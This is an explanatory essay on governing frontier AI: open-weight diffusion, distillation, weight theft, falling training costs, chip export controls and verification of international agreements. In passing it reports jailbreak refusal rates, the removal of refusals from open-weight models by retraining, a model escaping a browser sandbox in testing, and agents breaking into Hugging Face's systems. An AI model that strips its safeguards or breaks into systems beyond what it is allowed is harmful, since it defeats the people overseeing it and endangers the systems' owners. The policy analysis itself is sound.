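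Dual use causes the most trouble for agreements that permit one purpose and forbid another. Governments could avoid this problem by limiting the total compute used for training, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would then need to check only how much compute was used, which is easier than checking what it was used for. But the limit would be harder for states to accept, because every state would have to give up civil benefits along with military ones.

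### The case against the non-proliferation model

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. They were responding to AI leaders such as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. They note that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. They also argue that AI has no scarce input like enriched uranium that a group of suppliers could keep from everyone else. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them past export controls and competitors may learn to make them.

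Horowitz and Kahn's most original point is that an AI model's value, like an aircraft's, depends on how well it performs, so an old model loses its advantage as better ones appear. Nuclear weapons are different because a state either has them or doesn't, and even an old, crude bomb transforms how other countries treat it. The non-proliferation system tries to keep states from ever crossing that threshold. Horowitz and Kahn see no such threshold for AI, and think export controls can only delay competitors from catching up.

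This argument works well for competition between states but less well for crime. An old model keeps its abilities even as newer ones surpass it. If it can break into a hospital's computers this year, it can do so next year unless the hospital has repaired the flaws. A government worried about such attacks therefore has reason to keep the model from spreading even after the leading armies have lost interest in it.

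The argument also counts against the dominance claim. If AI's value rises by degrees, the first state to get a better model gains an advantage, but it doesn't cross a threshold that puts everyone else in its power. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might be an exception and give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Superintelligence would then separate states that have it from those that don't, as the bomb does, and the argument about AI's value over time would no longer hold.

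They would rather build on bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for particular products or activities. These bodies are better suited to making products safe than to restraining rival armies, because aviation standards work largely through airlines and governments that want planes to keep crossing borders.

Horowitz and Kahn also cast doubt on the AI cartel by pointing out that export cartels work only if members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. The members of Vaynman and Volpe's cartel would offer military AI and access to rich markets, which would attract other countries only if the alternatives were clearly worse.

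### Restricting users instead of the model

Even if a dangerous ability can't be separated from a useful one inside a model, the company that runs the model can decide who gets to use it. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and run separate programs, called classifiers, that check for misuse and can block it. They can also offer tiered access, which gives people whose identity and work they have checked more freedom than the public.

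OpenAI used all of these with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model it released in September 2026. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety rules. At that level, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, it broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer running the browser.

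The restricted public version could review code for security problems but would not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's full cyber abilities. According to Fortune (2026), they included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

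OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, one of two tiers for approved security workers. Blue offers general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. The other tier, Daybreak Red, offers specialised models for jobs such as testing exploits.

OpenAI tested Astra on jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, although the classifiers might have stopped some of those. OpenAI produced these figures from its own set of tests.

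Restrictions also get in the way of honest users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security and tasks with no obvious connection to security. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) had already reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI had responded with a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol for defenders it had vetted.

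Tiered access is a reasonable way to keep dangerous abilities from criminals. A hospital's security team and a gang may type the same request, but the hospital can prove who it is. Tiered access does far less to limit what states do. The US government was among the first to get Astra's full abilities, so a rival government would see tiered access as a way of choosing which states are armed. The company making that choice is private, and according to Fortune it regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue.

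The method works only while the developer controls the weights. Astra runs on computers operated by OpenAI or its partners, where the classifiers can check users' requests and OpenAI can close an account. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without those checks. The model's refusals are part of its weights, so a user can weaken or remove them with further training. The developer can't recall downloaded copies or find out who has them.

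The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that some security researchers feel the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. But those attackers are limited to what open-weight models can do. Restricting Astra therefore protects people as long as no open-weight model can match its cyber abilities, and defenders can use that time to fix the flaws it finds.

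## How AI capabilities spread

Keeping a model like Astra from criminals delays their access to its abilities, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly other developers can match it. An ability spreads faster through copies of the finished model than through ideas that let someone else build a similar one, but the ideas are harder to contain.

### Research papers and people

Until a few years ago, AI developers published much of what they learned. OpenAI described the design, training data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute the change to competition and worries about misuse. They thought new methods were spreading mostly through employees who changed companies, and otherwise through leaks or independent discovery by rivals.

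A published method becomes available to every developer on the same day. A researcher who changes jobs brings only what she remembers, but that includes the approaches that failed, which papers rarely mention. Either way, the developer who learns the method still needs chips, data and engineers to train a model. Companies can slow the spread by publishing less, but they have less control over where their staff go, because California, where several leading developers are based, does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor.

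Keeping a training method secret also doesn't hide that it works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers, but didn't disclose how it was trained. Competitors could see from the product that the approach was worth pursuing. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes as the first really capable open reasoning model. DeepSeek also published an account of how it trained R1, which spread the idea to everyone else.

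### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights immediately gives its full capabilities to anyone with the hardware to run it. The largest open models need expensive servers, but smaller ones can run on a home computer's graphics card. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, includes a 2025 estimate that these smaller models match the frontier within a year or less.

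In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Its researchers combine results from many tests into one capability score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. They then averaged the gaps in time. This method favoured the open models, which only had to beat the older leader in 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. When the researchers required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

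The real gap may be larger. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and that leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag can also be longer than average, as when open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4.

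Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability separately. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), it tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. It first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a security expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

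AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a model that was not the leader seven months earlier. A real network would be harder to attack because the simulated one had no defenders. The lag appeared to have narrowed to between four and seven months, from the six to ten that AISI measured in 2025.

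AISI warns against applying these figures beyond hacking. It also doubts that the figures can predict whether open models will soon match two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, got similar results. It judged GLM-5.2 about level with a closed model six months older overall and with one four months older on hacking. But it found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. A lag of a few months can leave a large gap in capability if an important advance happened in that time.

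Later tests suggest that the gap has not closed. In August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. That lag is longer than the one AISI found for short tasks, but the two organisations use different tests, so the lag may not have grown.

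A model six months behind the frontier can still do damage. Firefox's developers sometimes publish a security fix in the browser's code before users receive the update, which gives attackers a chance to study the flaw. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, and that each exploit needed only one click from the victim. Defenders use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend its systems when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI replied that this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster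 than a hospital can adapt.

Once an open model is finished, the developer's decision to publish it is the only remaining barrier to its spread worldwide. Governments could try to influence that decision, but The Next Web reports that the voluntary American scheme for reviewing frontier models' cyber risks excludes open models. Even a binding American rule would not apply to the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek.

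### Distillation

A developer can also learn from a closed model without seeing its weights. In distillation, the developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer's model gains the abilities that the questions drew out, at a fraction of the cost of developing them from scratch.

An early example was DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that it kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities using 3 per cent of the training compute. DistilBERT's makers had full access to BERT, including the probabilities it gave to each possible word, but a company distilling a rival's chatbot usually sees only the text of its answers, and often not the reasoning behind them.

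In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI complained to Congress about DeepSeek the same month, and in April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused organisations based mainly in China of deliberate campaigns to copy American models this way. The Chinese government rejected the charge. Critics of the accusations replied that distillation is common, and that American companies had themselves trained on books and websites without asking the owners.

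The accusations are plausible, but outsiders cannot check Anthropic's logs, and the company was also campaigning for tighter limits on chip sales to China. Going by Anthropic's own figures, distillation seems to have mattered more to some developers than to others. It attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, roughly 1 per cent of the total, which seems too few to account for most of what DeepSeek's models can do.

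Distillation may also explain some weaknesses of Chinese models. When AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason. This could be because American developers block many advanced hacking requests, leaving a student model few good answers to copy. If so, safeguards against criminal use also slow the spread of a model's most dangerous abilities to rival developers.

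To limit distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, developers can close suspicious accounts, refuse customers from certain countries and hide their model's reasoning. But developers make their money by selling answers, and a determined rival can buy them through intermediaries. The rival's model usually remains somewhat behind, because a stronger model has to be in use before anyone can distill it.

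### Theft of weights

Theft can give others a frontier model without any lag, even one its developer has never released. Spies might tamper with the developer's equipment, break into its network or bribe an employee. Models can also leak more simply. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online.

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in the RAND study *Securing AI Model Weights*, identified 38 ways an attacker might get hold of a model's weights. They then defined five security levels according to the attackers each should stop:

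| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a limited, opportunistic effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority |

To reach the higher security levels, a company has to keep fewer copies of the weights, let fewer people access them, and monitor everything that leaves the systems holding them. The size of the file helps a little, because a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight. A company that limits how fast data can leave may therefore notice a theft before it finishes. Nevo and colleagues expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach level 5.

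Someone who steals a model still needs chips to run it, and gets only one version. Without the training methods and the staff who developed them, the thief may struggle to build the next one. Being stuck with an ageing model matters less to a criminal gang than to a state in a long competition, unless the state can use the stolen model to speed up its own research.

### The falling cost of training

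Even if nobody leaked, sold or stole anything, the cost of reproducing an AI ability would fall. Pilz and colleagues attribute this to better chips, which provide roughly twice as much computing per dollar every two years, and better algorithms, which get more performance from the same amount of computing. Training a program to identify the objects in a standard set of photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

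Suppose an ability costs $100 million to train today. The table shows what it would cost later if the price fell by a constant factor each year.

| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $33 million | $11 million | $3.7 million |
| 6-fold | $17 million | $2.8 million | $0.46 million |
| 20-fold | $5 million | $250,000 | $12,500 |
| 60-fold | $1.7 million | $28,000 | $460 |

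If costs fall at the slowest rate, a mid-sized company could afford the ability after three years. If they fall sixfold a year, a university department or a well-funded criminal group could afford it in the same time. These costs cover only a single successful training run, and a newcomer would also have to pay for staff, data and failed attempts.

Researchers disagree about which row is closest to the truth. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several estimates of about threefold or fourfold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at sixfold. They put 179 models on a common scale of capability and assumed that

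C = k log F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. The number k gives the benefit of extra compute when everything else stays the same. They estimated it from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes, and got 0.168 on average. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. A developer who only wants to keep C constant can therefore let log F fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, which means using roughly a sixth of the compute.

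The answer depends heavily on k. The two older Llama families imply a four- or fivefold fall each year, while the newest implies a twentyfold fall. Ho and colleagues give an overall range from no improvement to fiftyfold. They measured only compute, so cheaper chips would reduce the dollar cost further.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a much higher figure the same month in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each fixed level of capability, the paper fits a line to the smallest amount of training compute that any model had needed to reach that level so far. The median line falls sixteenfold a year, and an average that gives more weight to the levels the analyst trusted most falls sixtyfold. MIRI was more cautious about the following year, forecasting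 a fall of about twentyfold, with an 80 per cent chance of between twofold and two-hundredfold.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI asked how little compute a follower would need to catch up, which is the more relevant question for diffusion. Ho and colleagues based their sixfold figure on models that set new records, and their estimate rose to ninefold when they used the models with the most efficient training recipes. They also excluded distilled models, because a student model's compute total omits the compute used to train its teacher.

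But MIRI's method is fragile. Epoch AI points out that such lines often rest on a handful of models and have occasionally produced absurd results, such as thirty-thousandfold a year. Developers also tune models for the tests, which makes progress look faster. Epoch AI's newsletter estimates about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of two to fifty, though its author suggests the guess might change from one day to the next.

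DeepSeek-V3 provides a rough check. According to Epoch AI's data, it scored higher than the original GPT-4 with about a sixth of the training compute, 21 months later. This means the compute needed for a given score fell a little under threefold a year, or more after allowing for DeepSeek-V3's higher score. A more efficient model may have been possible, so this is closer to a minimum than a best estimate. It seems safe to assume that the compute needed falls at least severalfold a year, but unwise to plan around a more exact figure.

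### Why the leaders can stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that the same budget buys better performance than before, which helps the largest developers as well as those trying to catch up.

In one thought experiment, a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual each have a fixed budget, and none can yet afford to train an AI with a particular ability. As training becomes more efficient, the large developer gets the ability first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large developer has moved on to abilities the other two can't reach. In practice, the large developer's budget also grows. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. So the biggest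 spenders can pull further ahead of most of the world even while everyone gains access to what used to be the frontier.

Some improvements also favour whoever has the most compute. Epoch AI describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer needed about 6 times less compute in a tiny training run, and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. Even the largest runs were tiny by commercial standards, so nobody knows whether the pattern continues. If it does, a small developer who adopts the same methods as a large one will gain less from them.

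The leader's advantage shrinks if an ability has a ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program hardly matters. Some dangerous abilities may have a ceiling too. Once a model can explain how to make a particular pathogen, a stronger model adds little to the danger, and Pilz and colleagues doubt that the stronger model could always find a cure. But in contests such as financial trading, and perhaps in parts of warfare, a small edge over an opponent can matter a great deal.

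### Which kinds of control survive

Diffusion does little to weaken ordinary product safety rules, because the government can still fine the seller. It does much more to weaken attempts to keep an ability from criminals permanently. On the evidence from 2026, hacking abilities reach open-weight models within about four to seven months, and falling costs would spread them within a few years even if developers stopped publishing weights. A government can still use the delay to require early reports of dangerous abilities from developers, get software flaws repaired, and restrict the other things an attacker needs. For example, Pilz and colleagues suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would hinder someone who already had instructions for making a pathogen. The delay is less useful if there is still no defence when it ends.

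The newest and most capable general-purpose systems are easier to oversee, because only a few developers can afford to train them and those developers usually discover new abilities first. Governments can therefore inspect this year's models without watching everyone who can reproduce last year's. Specialised models are an exception. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3, so a dangerous biological model might never appear on a list of the largest training runs.

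A long pause in development would be harder to maintain than oversight. If the leading companies stopped at some dangerous level of capability, reaching it would keep getting cheaper for everyone else, and more developers would have to agree to the pause each year. Pilz and colleagues think an extended pause might need global coordination and strict control of computing resources, and they are not sure these measures would be enough. Oversight of the newest systems also depends on security at the companies that build them, because a theft could give a rival state a model on the day its developer finished training it.

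## Chips and data centres as a point of control

The best argument that governments can control frontier AI starts with chips. A developer can copy a model's weights or an algorithm for almost nothing, but not a chip. Anyone who wants to train a frontier model has to buy or rent a great many chips, put them in buildings and supply them with electricity.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) find that compute is easier to govern than the other things a developer needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Governments can detect large clusters of chips because the clusters take up a lot of space and power. They can also deny someone compute, because whoever holds a chip can cut off other users, while nobody can take back an algorithm once it has been downloaded. Finally, a regulator who knows how many chips a company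 has, how fast they are and how long they ran can calculate the most computing the company could have done, but no one can make a similar calculation for talent.

Compute also has a strong effect on what a model can do. The amount used to train notable models doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023. Chips improved much more slowly, so developers got most of the increase by spending more and using more chips.

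### The companies that make the chips

Very few companies can do the hardest work in making an advanced chip. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns onto silicon and took decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC in Taiwan depends on those machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. In 2020 it had about 90 per cent of the contract manufacturing market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. The American company Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing the graphics processors used in data centres. Outside China, most AI developers rent their chips from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

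These market shares are several years old, but they show why a few governments acting together could cut off most of the supply. But unlike enriched uranium, advanced chips are scarce only because few companies know how to make them, and others can learn. By 2023, a Chinese manufacturer was producing fairly advanced chips for Huawei's phones. Sastry and colleagues also note that some analysts think factories could make high-end chips without ASML's best machines, though much less efficiently.

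### What a training run looks like from outside

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40 per cent of that speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The developer then needs

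5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (7.8 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 160,000 chips.

An Nvidia system with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 20,000 systems would draw 204 megawatts. That is more than 100,000 American homes use, even without counting cooling, storage and most of the networking. A developer willing to take 180 days could use half as many chips.

Outsiders could spot a large data centre from satellite photographs of the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines, or from the permits and grid connection its owner will usually have applied for. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023, so analysts would have a short list of places to watch. A state could hide a site underground or inside another industrial plant, but Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way.

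Satellite images of data centres can help an analyst estimate what AI models a country could train, but they don't show what the chips are being used for. Most large data centres in 2024 did not specialise in AI, and most AI computing went into running finished models rather than training new ones.

### How an agreement might be checked

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two jobs. Inspectors have to check that the computing a state declares follows the rules, and that the state isn't doing any large-scale computing it hasn't declared. The second job is harder, because it is easier for a state to show inspectors a data centre than to prove that it has no others.

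An international chip registry would help with that search. Each chip would go on a list when it left the factory, and its owner would report any sale or move. Inspectors could then visit data centres and compare the chips in the racks with the list. The registry would have to be very accurate, though. If it covered ten million H100-class chips and 2 per cent were unaccounted for, those 200,000 chips would be more than enough for the training run above.

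Inspectors could use other equipment to check what the listed chips were doing. Power meters would show whether the chips were working harder than the declared job required. Network taps would record the data passing between chips, so inspectors could look for traffic that didn't fit the declaration. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the declared training on computers they trusted to see whether they got the same result.

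A developer won't want to hand a rival its code, data and weights for such a test. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way around this. As the chips work, trusted hardware produces a cryptographic commitment, a short code that identifies the data without revealing it. The developer later takes the data to a neutral data centre that both states have helped build and secure. Computers there confirm that the data matches the commitment and test whether it follows the rules. Each side receives the result without seeing the other's secrets. The inspecting state can keep its tests secret too, so the developer can't prepare a model just to pass them.

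Some parts of such a system exist, while others are still research:

| Method | What it could check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and intelligence | Large or undeclared sites | In use, but cannot reliably show what chips are doing |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Whether employees know of violations | Could start soon, but effectiveness is unclear |
| International chip registry with inspections | Whether chips are where their owners say | Proposed |
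| Power meters and similar sensors | Whether total computing matches the declaration | Needs research and tamper-proof equipment |
| Network taps | Whether chips ran only the declared job | Needs research, but could work with existing chips |
| Security features inside chips | Which code and data the chips used | Some on sale, but not proven against a major power |
| Neutral data centre | Whether secret models and data follow the rules | Proposed |

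The most advanced piece is confidential computing, a feature of some recent Nvidia chips that lets people run a program on private data and see only the result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined inspected code together and ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use this approach widely now, but warns that its designers didn't build it to resist the United States or China, and that it might be foolhardy to assume neither country could break it.

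Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing in 2025, but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. They are more hopeful about separate devices than about new features inside chips, because designing new chips and replacing the old ones would take years. Baker and colleagues are also optimistic, but they expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The systems both groups describe are untested at full scale. Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI inside weapons, which move around and which armies are especially reluctant to open to inspection.

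### When inspection reveals too much

Inspections can fail for political reasons even if they work technically. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom agree to limit weapons, even when both sides would save money by doing so, because inspectors also learn secrets unrelated to the agreement. This is the problem behind Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone". Fear of cheating isn't a full explanation, because a state could let inspectors in and prove that it was complying.

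An agreement therefore has to meet two conditions. Inspections must give the inspecting side a good enough chance of catching a violation. They must also not reveal so much that the inspecting side would gain more by breaking the agreement and using what it had learned than by keeping to it. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

Coe and Vaynman also work out how good detection has to be. For an agreement without inspectors, and ignoring the small effect of delay, their condition is

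[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the total benefit of an agreement, G is what the cheater gains from success compared with being punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the benefit a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain.

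With illustrative values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, k = 1 and G = 50, the agreement holds if the rival detects at least a third of failed attempts. If G, the gain from success, doubles to 100, the rival must detect about 89 per cent. If G reaches 120, even perfect detection isn't enough, because a one-in-ten chance of success is still worth taking. The claim that the first to a breakthrough dominates is in effect a claim that G is enormous. A government that accepts this claim will demand nearly perfect verification, and may refuse an agreement even then.

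Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction kept other countries suspicious and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wanted them so it could watch Germany. The most successful agreement of that time limited large warships, which spies could count without inspectors. During the Cold War, most American-Soviet agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from a distance.

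AI data centres raise the same difficulty. A registry works best if inspectors know where every chip is, but an army that relies on its chips won't want to give a rival a list of targets. Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centres built into containers, which a state could move to secret locations with monitoring equipment still attached. They also advise governments to keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that inspectors can visit without seeing it.

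A testing program could reveal less than a human inspector would. Both sides can read the program in advance and confirm that it reports only whether a model follows the rules, whereas a person remembers whatever they see. If this works, it would weaken the argument that AI belongs in the dead zone. But it requires hardware that neither state can secretly alter, which is one of the main unsolved problems.

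### Would China cheat?

Some critics think this effort would be wasted on a rival that intends to cheat. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make this case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that the United States would obey an AI treaty because its courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that China did not. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's record on arms control. They also think China wants a treaty because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down while it caught up.

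Dodge and Hochberg consider meaningful verification almost impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. They say that chip-hours, weights and talent cannot be inspected or capped. They argue that the United States should keep chips and chipmaking tools away from China and develop AI as fast as it can, rather than sign a treaty.

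One reply is that verification is meant for rivals who would cheat. Coe and Vaynman point out that neither side has to trust the other if monitoring can catch violations quickly. Harack and colleagues assume that each state will look for ways around the rules. The Soviet record gives some support to inspection. The Soviet Union broke the biological weapons ban, which had no inspectors, on a huge scale, but it mostly complied with missile limits that the United States could monitor. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, arms control is possible in tense times, and people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

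Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also requires tracking chips. If American officials can find out whether a shipment to Singapore ended up in China, inspectors with China's permission should be able to learn at least as much about chips in a declared data centre. A limit on total training compute would also avoid the problem of separating a model's legitimate uses, such as writing a legal brief, from harmful ones, such as writing a phishing campaign.

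Still, their objection has force, because the equipment for checking a hostile state's computations isn't ready. An American president who signed a strict treaty today would rely heavily on spies and whistleblowers. Verification also doesn't answer their point about catching up, since a treaty that froze AI at a certain level would let China legally reach that level while the United States stood still. American negotiators would have to decide whether the added safety was worth giving up some of their lead.

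Controls by one side might make a treaty unnecessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the possibility that the United States could keep its lead through strong controls on chip exports and very strong protection of model weights. The export controls have been in place for four years, so there is some evidence on how well they work.

### The record of American export controls

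In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to China of the chips most useful for AI, along with advanced equipment for making them. It tightened the rules a year later. China still obtained some restricted chips. In February 2025, prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading the suppliers Dell and Supermicro about where servers containing Nvidia chips would end up. Chinese organisations also looked for restricted chips to rent. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review of more than 50 tender documents, which found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access through cloud services. (The AI model Claude largely wrote the part of their article that lists these cases, as they acknowledge, but it cites news reports for them.)

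Washington then loosened its own rules. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia, President Trump said the company could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 belongs to the Hopper family, like the H100, and is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions set in January. Nvidia could ship China at most half as many chips as it shipped to American customers for domestic use. Laboratories in the United States had to test the chips first, and the government charged a 25 per cent tariff when the chips entered the country on their way to China.

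Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported in July that more Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s but that deliveries were still negligible. Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper products to China then grew to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. By that time the Chinese government was holding back imports because it wanted companies to use Chinese chips. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

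On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced, without explaining why, that it was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China. The day before, the US government had moved to close the rental route. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the new rules bar advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. China promised countermeasures. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rules could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year, though Nvidia expected other buyers to make up for the lost sales.

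This history supports the claim that governments can control chips physically, since nobody could have held copies of an encryption program in Hong Kong the way the 600,000 chips were held. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the waiting chips could have done nearly four of the 90-day training runs described above at once. A company with only 10,000 H200s would need about four years for one such run, unless it had other chips.

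The record gives less reason to expect that governments will use this control consistently. Within about a year, American policy moved from a ban to licensed sales and then towards tighter limits. Commercial lobbying helped loosen the policy, much as it had with encryption. China's response also suggests that denying a country chips gives it a reason to make its own. If China succeeds, the United States will lose its main means of pressure. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that supply-chain bottlenecks will last another five to ten years, and they expect ten only if enforcement improves.

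The controls also did not stop Chinese developers from producing open-weight models that trail the best American ones by only months. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, but nobody can test that. The controls have at most delayed China, and they do not set a verified limit on what either country may build.

### Smaller and more scattered training

Controls on chips work best when training a dangerous model takes many chips, and that number falls as training becomes more efficient. The table shows how the number would fall for the run that takes 160,000 chips today, at two of the rates discussed earlier, assuming chips don't improve.

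| Years from now | If the compute needed falls threefold a year | If it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53,000 chips, 68 megawatts | 27,000 chips, 34 megawatts |
| 2 | 18,000 chips, 23 megawatts | 4,400 chips, 6 megawatts |
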